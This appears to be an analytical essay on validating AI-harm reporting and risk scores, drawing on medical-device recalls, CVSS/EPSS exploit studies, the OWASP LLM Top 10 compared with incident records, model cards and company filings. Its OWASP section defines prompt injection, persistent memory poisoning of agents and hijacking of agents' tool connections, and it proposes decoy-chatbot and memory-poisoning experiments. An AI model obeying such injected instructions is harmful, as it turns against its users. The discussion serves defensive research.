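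Many reports about AI-enabled devices may have nothing to do with AI. A Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. An earlier analysis of 266 events, described in Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, attributed 82% to problems acquiring the data the AI needed and 11% to the devices themselves, including their algorithms.

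Some failures can't appear in any single report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 have it. The device is badly calibrated, but no individual result is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance could still be healthy.

### Recalls as an outside check

Testing these reports requires known answers, and recalls could provide some of them. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI-enabled devices, 43 of which were recalled. They searched for each device in MAUDE and in safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries.

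| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with a record in either source were about ten times as likely to have been recalled as those with none. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source, so a regulator who relied on these records would have missed them.

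Missing information was associated with recalls. Of the 18 devices with a problem coded as "insufficient information", 9 had a recall, compared with 34 of the other 885. After adjustment for other factors, the estimated recall rate was about three times as high, though the plausible range was 0.9 to 12.9 times.

The records and the recalls are not independent, which weakens these comparisons. Users receive a European safety notice about a corrective action, which may be the recall itself. The study also counted every record up to August 2024, including any that appeared after a recall. A proper test would use only records from before each recall, and only recalls that began with something other than user reports, such as a laboratory finding.

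### Versions, products, misuse and missing trials

A drug keeps the same active ingredient, but AI products such as ChatGPT can change under the same name. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, also changed this way. According to Tuoi Tre News, its manufacturer added AI in 2021, and the FDA received eight reports about it in the three years or so before that and at least 100 in the four years after. Two patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their strokes. The current owner says there is no credible evidence that it did. The number of operations may also have risen, and eight earlier reports are too few to compare the mix of harms before and after the change.

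Combining reports from different versions of a system can hide which version has the high ROR. Suppose our chatbot's 200 reports are split equally between two versions, with 5 self-harm reports for the old version and 25 for the new one. Compared with all other systems, the old version has an ROR of 0.9 and the new one has an ROR of 5.7, but the combined ROR is 3.0.

It is also unclear what should count as the product. Harpaz and colleagues used a standard vocabulary to convert every brand name to its active ingredient, but AI has no agreed vocabulary of this kind. If a bank builds a chatbot on a model from OpenAI, a harmful answer could count against the chatbot, the model or both. Even regulated medical AI has this problem. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) found in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* that most databases don't mark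 which devices use AI. A device's name can differ between countries or change between a clinical study and approval, and researchers often can't tell whether evidence about an earlier version applies to the current one.

Drug safety mostly concerns people who take a medicine as intended. Harpaz and colleagues excluded drug abuse and misuse from their reference set because such cases are hard to identify in the data. An AI reference set could hardly exclude misuse, since fraud and other deliberate misuse make up a large share of reported AI harm. But victims of a voice-cloning scam seldom know which program the scammer used. Scammers also choose their tools, so a program's share of fraud reports may reflect its price and popularity as well as its safeguards.

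Finally, true pairs in drug safety can be based on randomised trials, but most AI products reach the public without one. US rules don't require patient testing even for most AI-enabled medical devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that most devices cleared up to July 2023 had no study design reported in their public summary or in a peer-reviewed article.

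### A reference set for AI harms

An entry in an AI reference set would have to name the product, the model version and the setting, define the harm, and give the date when the evidence became public. "Chatbot and self-harm" would be too vague. Mengesha and colleagues' monitoring questions could be a template for defining the harm. The verdict would have to come from evidence other than incident reports.

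Suppose a developer releases an update to half of its users, chosen at random, and checks a sample of conversations from both groups. If the new version encourages self-harm far more often, and follow-up shows that more of its users get hurt, the update and the harm are a true pair. If complaints rise after another update but both groups have the same rate of harm, that update and the harm are a false pair. Such pairs make better negative controls than obviously unrelated ones, such as a translation app and car crashes, because they resemble the false alarms that a method has to reject.

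Developers could do this work, but they have a stake in the verdicts. A regulator could require them to give independent researchers access to their logs and old versions, and a panel that hadn't seen the incident counts could then decide each case. The FDA could start with medical devices, where it already has recalls and the power to demand information. The set would also need constant updating. Harpaz and colleagues, who kept 62 true pairs after starting with 975 label changes, concluded that keeping such a set current would take a community effort.

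Researchers could use the same set to test a risk score directly, without incident counts, by checking how often the score ranked true pairs above false ones. This would test whether the score identifies real problems, but not whether it gets their frequency or severity right.

A small set would give only a rough estimate of the share of true pairs a method finds. With 44 true pairs, as in EU-ADR, an estimate of 64% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Estimating the share separately for fraud, self-harm and discrimination would require a set several times as large.

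## Risk scores and rankings tested against incident records

Software security researchers have tested risk scores against recorded attacks for more than a decade. Public databases give each known software flaw an identifier, whether or not anyone has attacked it, so researchers can compare the flaws that attackers used with those they did not. AI incident databases lack this comparison group because they list only systems that reportedly caused or nearly caused harm.

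### Severity, probability and known attacks

Most of these tests involve two scores and one record of attacks:

- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity. An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether an attack would expose confidential data. A formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores from 9.0 are "critical".
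- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates it daily, using information such as the flaw's age, its vendor and whether anyone has published attack code.
- The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is a list of flaws that attackers have already used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains it.

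FIRST, the organisation behind both scores, says CVSS measures severity and nobody should use it to measure risk. Many people do so anyway. In a survey of 196 CVSS users by Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), reported in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, 59% said they used it to decide which flaws to deal with first.

### How much a high CVSS score adds

In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) used a method that doctors had used to link smoking to lung cancer. In place of patients, they studied 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers exploit. They drew random samples of flaws with similar potential damage from three lists, repeated this 400 times, and counted how many of the sampled flaws were in Symantec's record.

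| Flaws sampled from | Exploited, CVSS of 6 or more | Exploited, CVSS below 6 | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published flaws | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.5 points |
| Flaws with published demonstration attacks | 11.8% | 1.3% | 10.5 points |
| Flaws in attack kits sold on the black market | 81.7% | 20.0% | 61.7 points |

Among all published flaws, a CVSS score of 6 or more therefore adds only 3.5 percentage points to the chance of exploitation. The score is still informative, since flaws scoring 6 or more were exploited at more than three times the rate of lower-scored flaws (5.0% against 1.4%). But a company that fixed every sampled flaw with a score of 6 or more would fix 19 that Symantec never saw exploited for each one it saw exploited. The result for attack kits is much less certain because that sample had only ten low-scored flaws.

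The 3.5 points also depend on the comparison group. When Allodi and Massacci matched flaws by the software they affected as well, the difference became negative, between about −3 and −20 points. They doubt this match was good, because a single flaw in a shared component can affect several browsers. Symantec's record is also unlikely to include attacks aimed at a single organisation, or flaws in software that few of its customers use.

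### Why two studies of EPSS disagree

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues developed the third version of EPSS and describe it in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). They trained it on attack attempts recorded by networks of sensors, then compared its forecasts with the attempts recorded in December 2022. Fixing the roughly 15% of flaws with the highest EPSS scores would have covered 90.4% of those that attackers targeted that month. Fixing the same number of flaws, chosen by CVSS score, would have covered 33.5%.

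Because EPSS scores are probabilities, Jacobs and colleagues could also test EPSS's calibration. The observed frequencies closely matched the forecasts. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.016, where 0 is perfect. Giving every flaw the average probability, about 4%, would have scored about 0.04.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They looked up the EPSS score of each of the 1,226 flaws in the KEV catalogue at the start of every month before CISA listed it. Only 244 (19.9%) had ever scored 0.5 or more. Another 275 had no earlier score, and leaving those out raises the share to 26%.

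This shows that EPSS seldom gave a strong warning, but it doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong. Suppose 20,000 flaws each have a 2% chance of exploitation and attackers exploit 400 of them. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even though none of the 400 scored above 0.5. A test of calibration has to include the flaws that attackers didn't exploit, which the KEV catalogue leaves out.

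Koscinski and colleagues also compared scores for 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 of which were in the catalogue of exploited flaws. Twelve of the 13 had a CVSS score above 7, while only one had an EPSS probability above 0.1. But more than half of all 600 flaws had a CVSS score of at least 7, so a high CVSS score did little to distinguish the exploited ones.

The two studies also use different records of exploitation. In December 2022 the sensors detected attempts against almost 8,000 flaws, and the KEV catalogue contained only 5.9% of these. Conversely, the sensors detected attempts that month against only 53% of the flaws in the catalogue. Attacks can also begin before CISA lists a flaw, so a flaw with a low score before listing may already have been under attack.

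The sensors count failed attempts and may also count security researchers' probes. They mostly detect attacks over a network, and they miss any attack they have no signature for. EPSS was trained on the same kind of sensor data that Jacobs and colleagues used to test it, so an attack the sensors can't detect would be missing from both the forecasts and the data used to check them.

### The same budget for both scores

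Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, avoided some of these problems. They reconstructed each flaw's two scores as they stood 30 days after publication, so later events couldn't influence them. They then selected the top 5% of flaws by each score, which made the two lists the same length, and counted how many flaws on each list CISA added to the catalogue in the next 180 days.

| Test | Share of flaws selected | Exploited flaws found with EPSS | Exploited flaws found with CVSS |
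|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, December 2022, sensors | About 15% | 90.4% | 33.5% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, flaws from March to December 2025, KEV | 5% | 40.0% (16 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, flaws from January to March 2026, KEV | 5% | 27.3% (3 of 11) | 36.4% (4 of 11) |

A random 5% of the 2025 flaws would have included about 2 of the 40. EPSS did much better and CVSS somewhat better, but 21 of the 40 were in neither selection.

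The CVSS result depends heavily on how ties are broken. Of the 38,368 flaws in the 2025 test, 3,743 scored exactly 9.8, but only 1,678 of the 1,919 places were left for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave those places to the flaws published earliest. Under a different rule, the CVSS result could have been anywhere from 3 to 9 of the 40, still below 16. For early 2026 the range is 1 to 5 of 11, so a different rule could have reversed the order of the two scores.

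CISA had already added 92 of the 2025 flaws to its KEV catalogue by day 30, so the test leaves out many of the flaws that attackers used fastest. Selecting flaws on day 7 instead gave EPSS 23 of 60 and CVSS 14, though a different tie-break could have raised the CVSS figure to 21.

### Scorers who disagree with themselves

A CVSS score also depends on who assigns it. In the 2025 test, most of the CVSS scores came from organisations other than the US National Vulnerability Database. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ignored those scores, CVSS found 1 of the 40 exploited flaws instead of 5.

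Wunder and colleagues measured this disagreement by asking each of 196 CVSS users to score four flaws. One CVSS question is whether an attack can affect anything beyond the flawed component. They studied this question on five flaws, and users split about 60% to 40% on each. Nine months later, 59 of the users scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Depending on the flaw, 34% to 56% of people changed their rating.

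Wunder and colleagues chose types of flaw that are common but hard to score, so scorers may disagree less about flaws in general. Still, a weak correlation between CVSS scores and attacks could partly reflect inconsistent scoring rather than a bad formula. EPSS applies one model to every flaw, but it uses the CVSS answers as inputs, so it inherits some of the same inconsistency.

### An expert ranking against 6,639 records

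The closest equivalent for AI tests the August 2026 edition of OWASP's top-ten list of security risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs). *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the expert vote behind that edition with incident records. Lambros and Wilson both help lead the OWASP project, but their analysis is not an official OWASP publication.

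About 29 practitioners rated the importance of 20 candidate risks. Lambros and Wilson collected 6,639 records for the incident ranking. Of these, 6,297 came from three databases of software flaws and only 342 from the AIAAIC Repository of AI harms. Three language models then voted on which of the 20 risks each record belonged to, if any.

Most of these records are reports of software flaws, so the term "incident" fits them only loosely. Such a report records that a weakness exists, whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm. The models assigned 2,394 records to none of the 20 risks. At least 2,052 of those must be reports of software flaws, because the corpus has only 342 AI-harm records. Lambros and Wilson nevertheless describe the 2,394 as real AI harms, such as biased hiring tools and mistaken facial recognition.

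### Correcting the classifier's mistakes

The models made many mistakes, so Lambros and Wilson did not use the raw counts. They estimated two properties of the labels for each risk. Precision is the share of records with a given label that really belong there, and recall is the share of the records that belong there that the models found. Leaving out uncertainty, the correction is:

estimated true count = labelled records × precision / recall

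Suppose the models give 100 records a label with a precision of 13%. Only 13 of those labels are correct. If those 13 are half of the true cases, the estimated total is 13 / 0.5, or 26.

Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that models search for relevant text. The statistical model carries the uncertainty in these figures through to the final ranks, so a risk with poorly measured labels gets a wide range of possible ranks. Confusingly, the paper describes low precision as leading to large upward corrections, although low precision should lower a count and only low recall should raise it.

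The correction is least reliable for the AI-harm records. Nobody checked the precision of their labels, and for 16 of the 20 risks nobody had measured recall either. For those 16, the statistical model starts from an assumed recall of about 1%. Dividing by 1% multiplies a count by 100, so a handful of news stories can greatly change a risk's rank.

The answer key is also weak. The project's author alone judged all 1,200 records in it. He first labelled each record without seeing the models' votes, and disagreed with them 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, he overruled them on 553 records (46%). If the 75% applies to all 1,200, he switched to the models' answer about 350 times, so the key may contain some of their mistakes. In a separate check on 46 incidents involving AI agents, the models reproduced 26% of the labels that other OWASP members had assigned.

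### Weak agreement

The expert ranking and the incident ranking had a weighted kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance-level agreement and small differences in rank count less than large ones. The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and moderate agreement. The comparison covers 17 of the 20 risks, because the corpus could not support an estimate for the other three.

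Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking "robust" because four language models relabelled the records in the answer key and none did better than the original labels. This test didn't use the experts' votes, so it can't support them. It shows at most that the incident ranking doesn't depend on the choice of model. The paper also reports that three of the four models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, are the same models that voted on the original labels.

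Some positions match. For example, sensitive information disclosure, in which an application reveals private data, is near the top of both rankings. The five largest disagreements are below, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of agents' tool connections | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
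| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

The four main possible explanations for such a gap are that the experts are wrong, that someone prevented the harm, that the threat is too new to have produced incidents, and that the record is skewed.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them. Lambros and Wilson say it ranks low in incidents because developers defend against it, so few attacks succeed and become public. This explanation would make sense for a record of successful attacks, but about 95% of the corpus describes software flaws, and blocking an attack doesn't remove a published flaw from a database.

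A skewed record seems at least as likely. Each record gets only one label, and prompt injection is a method rather than a result. If an attacker uses it to steal customer data, the models might label the record "sensitive information disclosure". Lambros and Wilson note that the models also have trouble separating prompt injection from attacks that reveal an application's hidden instructions, because many real incidents involve both.

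The experts could also be overrating prompt injection. It was first on the 2025 list, and voters may have started from that order. Novelty is the least likely explanation, because researchers had described the attack by 2022.

Giving every record two labels, one for the method and one for the result, would show how much the labelling affects the rankings. If prompt injection then moves towards the top of the list of methods, the single label had caused it to be undercounted. To test whether defences are preventing incidents, researchers could set up decoy chatbots, some with defences and some without. If attackers often succeed against the undefended chatbots and rarely against the others, defences explain the low count. If attackers seldom try, the experts have probably ranked the risk too high.

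### Misinformation and deliberate abuse

Misinformation ranks second in the incident data. Prevention and novelty cannot explain this high rank, because both would lower it. Either the experts underrate misinformation or it is overrepresented in the data.

Lambros and Wilson mostly blame the incident record. AIAAIC contains many deepfakes, and the categories overlap. A fake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, weaponised abuse, or an attack that uses images to get past a safety filter.

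The experts may also have answered a narrower question. They ranked weaknesses in applications built on language models, and a fake video can mislead voters without exploiting any such weakness. Both rankings could then be right about different things. But security specialists may pay too little attention to people harmed by applications they don't use.

Two coders who haven't seen either ranking could separate these explanations by splitting the misinformation records into cases where an application misled its own user, such as a shop's chatbot inventing a refund policy, and cases of deliberate fakes. If the first group alone still ranked near the top, the experts would have underrated the risk. If it fell to the middle, the category would have been too broad.

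The models labelled 863 records as weaponised LLM abuse, which the experts ranked 17th. Lambros and Wilson again point to deepfakes and disinformation. But the corpus has only 342 AI-harm records, so at least 521 of the 863 must be reports of software flaws. Reading a sample of those would quickly show whether the models had mislabelled them.

### New threats to AI agents

Persistent memory poisoning means planting false information or instructions in the memory an AI agent keeps between conversations. The other new threat involves the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools such as email and databases. An attacker who controls one of these connections may be able to control what the agent does.

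Both threats have almost no public incidents. Lambros and Wilson argue that the threats are too new to have many, and that expert judgment should count for more than incidents when a list is meant to warn people. That is reasonable, and a rank of 16 with an interval from 6 to 20 is weak evidence against the experts. But novelty can be used to defend any high ranking of a threat that hasn't caused harm, so the explanation should include a date by which incidents should appear if it is right.

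The experts could say now how many incidents they expect by the end of 2027, and how much use of agents that forecast assumes. If agents with memory spread as they expect and defences don't improve, but incidents still don't appear, the experts were probably wrong. Meanwhile, researchers can try to poison the memory of widely used agents under controlled conditions, which would show how easy the attack is, though not how often criminals will attempt it.

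### A quarter of the weight

The 2026 list combines the two rankings, with 75% of the weight on the vote and 25% on the incident data. Three risks take their position from the vote alone because the incident estimates were too poor. Lambros and Wilson blend standardised scores, but a simple average of ranks shows roughly what the weights do:

- Prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75
- Misinformation: 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25

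Prompt injection still ranks far ahead of misinformation. In this simplified version, misinformation would overtake it only if incidents had more than about 55% of the weight. The choice of weights therefore largely decides the most important disagreement in advance.

Giving the incident data a small weight is sensible for a list that companies need to use now, since the corpus is mostly software flaws and the labels are often wrong. The 25% weight is harder to defend because it is a judgment, not an estimate of how informative the data are. A low weight also reduces bias but doesn't remove it. For example, if deepfake stories inflate the misinformation score, a quarter of that inflation still enters the final score.

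The weight given to incidents should instead vary by risk. Incidents could get more weight where independent coders have confirmed the labels, and none where nobody has checked them. Publishing the two rankings side by side would also let readers see where they conflict. The blended list already includes this incident data, so researchers can no longer use the data to test it.

Lambros and Wilson write that data which agrees only weakly with the experts' vote is "doing exactly what it was designed to do". It is hard to see what result would have counted against the experts on this view, because strong agreement would have confirmed their ranking and weak agreement becomes a reason to give the data less weight.

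### Developers' lists of risks

A model card is a document in which developers describe an AI model and often its risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 cards from Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. GPT-4o extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the rest.

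They compared these with academic work in the MIT AI Risk Repository and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Each figure below is a share of the entries in its source.

| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

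Developers concentrated on discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and on technical failures and limitations (37%, compared with 24%). Rao and colleagues conclude that developers overlook malicious use.

That may be true, but the figures don't establish it. The share of mentions doesn't rank risks by importance, and nobody asked the developers to forecast incidents. Many of the mentions are copies, since 96% of the risk sections duplicated another card's. About 62% of the models are language models, whereas AIID also covers cars, robots and facial recognition. A developer describing how a model performs may also omit criminal misuse without believing it is rare.

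Rao and colleagues also interpret gaps differently depending on their direction. Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18% of the researchers' risks but only 4% of incidents, and Rao and colleagues credit the researchers with foresight because such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. When fraud incidents outnumber the developers' warnings about fraud, they blame the developers. Both judgments could be right, and the press may well miss slow harms. But it may also favour stories about fraud. Fraud complaints, court cases and surveys of victims could show whether 22% is too high.

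### Company filings before and after incidents

US securities law requires listed companies to disclose, in public filings, risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. These filings are dated, so they show which risks a company had named before an incident. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched filings to incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident. They used language models to sort the incidents and the disclosures into the same 24 types of risk.

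In 950 of the 1,901 cases (50%), the company involved did not disclose the relevant type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as software errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

Some matches would happen by chance, because a company that lists many risks will often have listed the one that occurs. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times.

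| Type of harm | Disclosed beforehand | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
| Harms to society | 1% | 29% |

Companies' warnings about system failures therefore matched the incidents only slightly better than chance. The near-absence of warnings about harms to society is much harder to explain by chance, and it also appeared within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the relevant risk before 66% of its system failures but before none of its harms to society.

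The companies may still have judged the risks correctly, because the filings have to cover what could cost investors money, and disinformation may harm the public without costing the company anything. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies should therefore have to disclose harm to others as well. The filings are a poor guide to that harm but may be a good guide to the companies' own losses, which the study didn't measure.

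The study also counts an error only when a company didn't warn about an incident, not when it gave a warning and no incident followed, so a company that listed all 24 types would have a perfect record. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies named more AI risks after the release of ChatGPT. Part of this improvement may come from longer lists.

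This study also shows why OWASP's "misinformation" category is hard to test. Allmendinger and colleagues separate false or misleading information, such as a chatbot's wrong answer, from deliberate disinformation and surveillance. Companies had no matching disclosure for at most 42% of incidents of the first type but for 97% of the second, a difference that a single category would have hidden.
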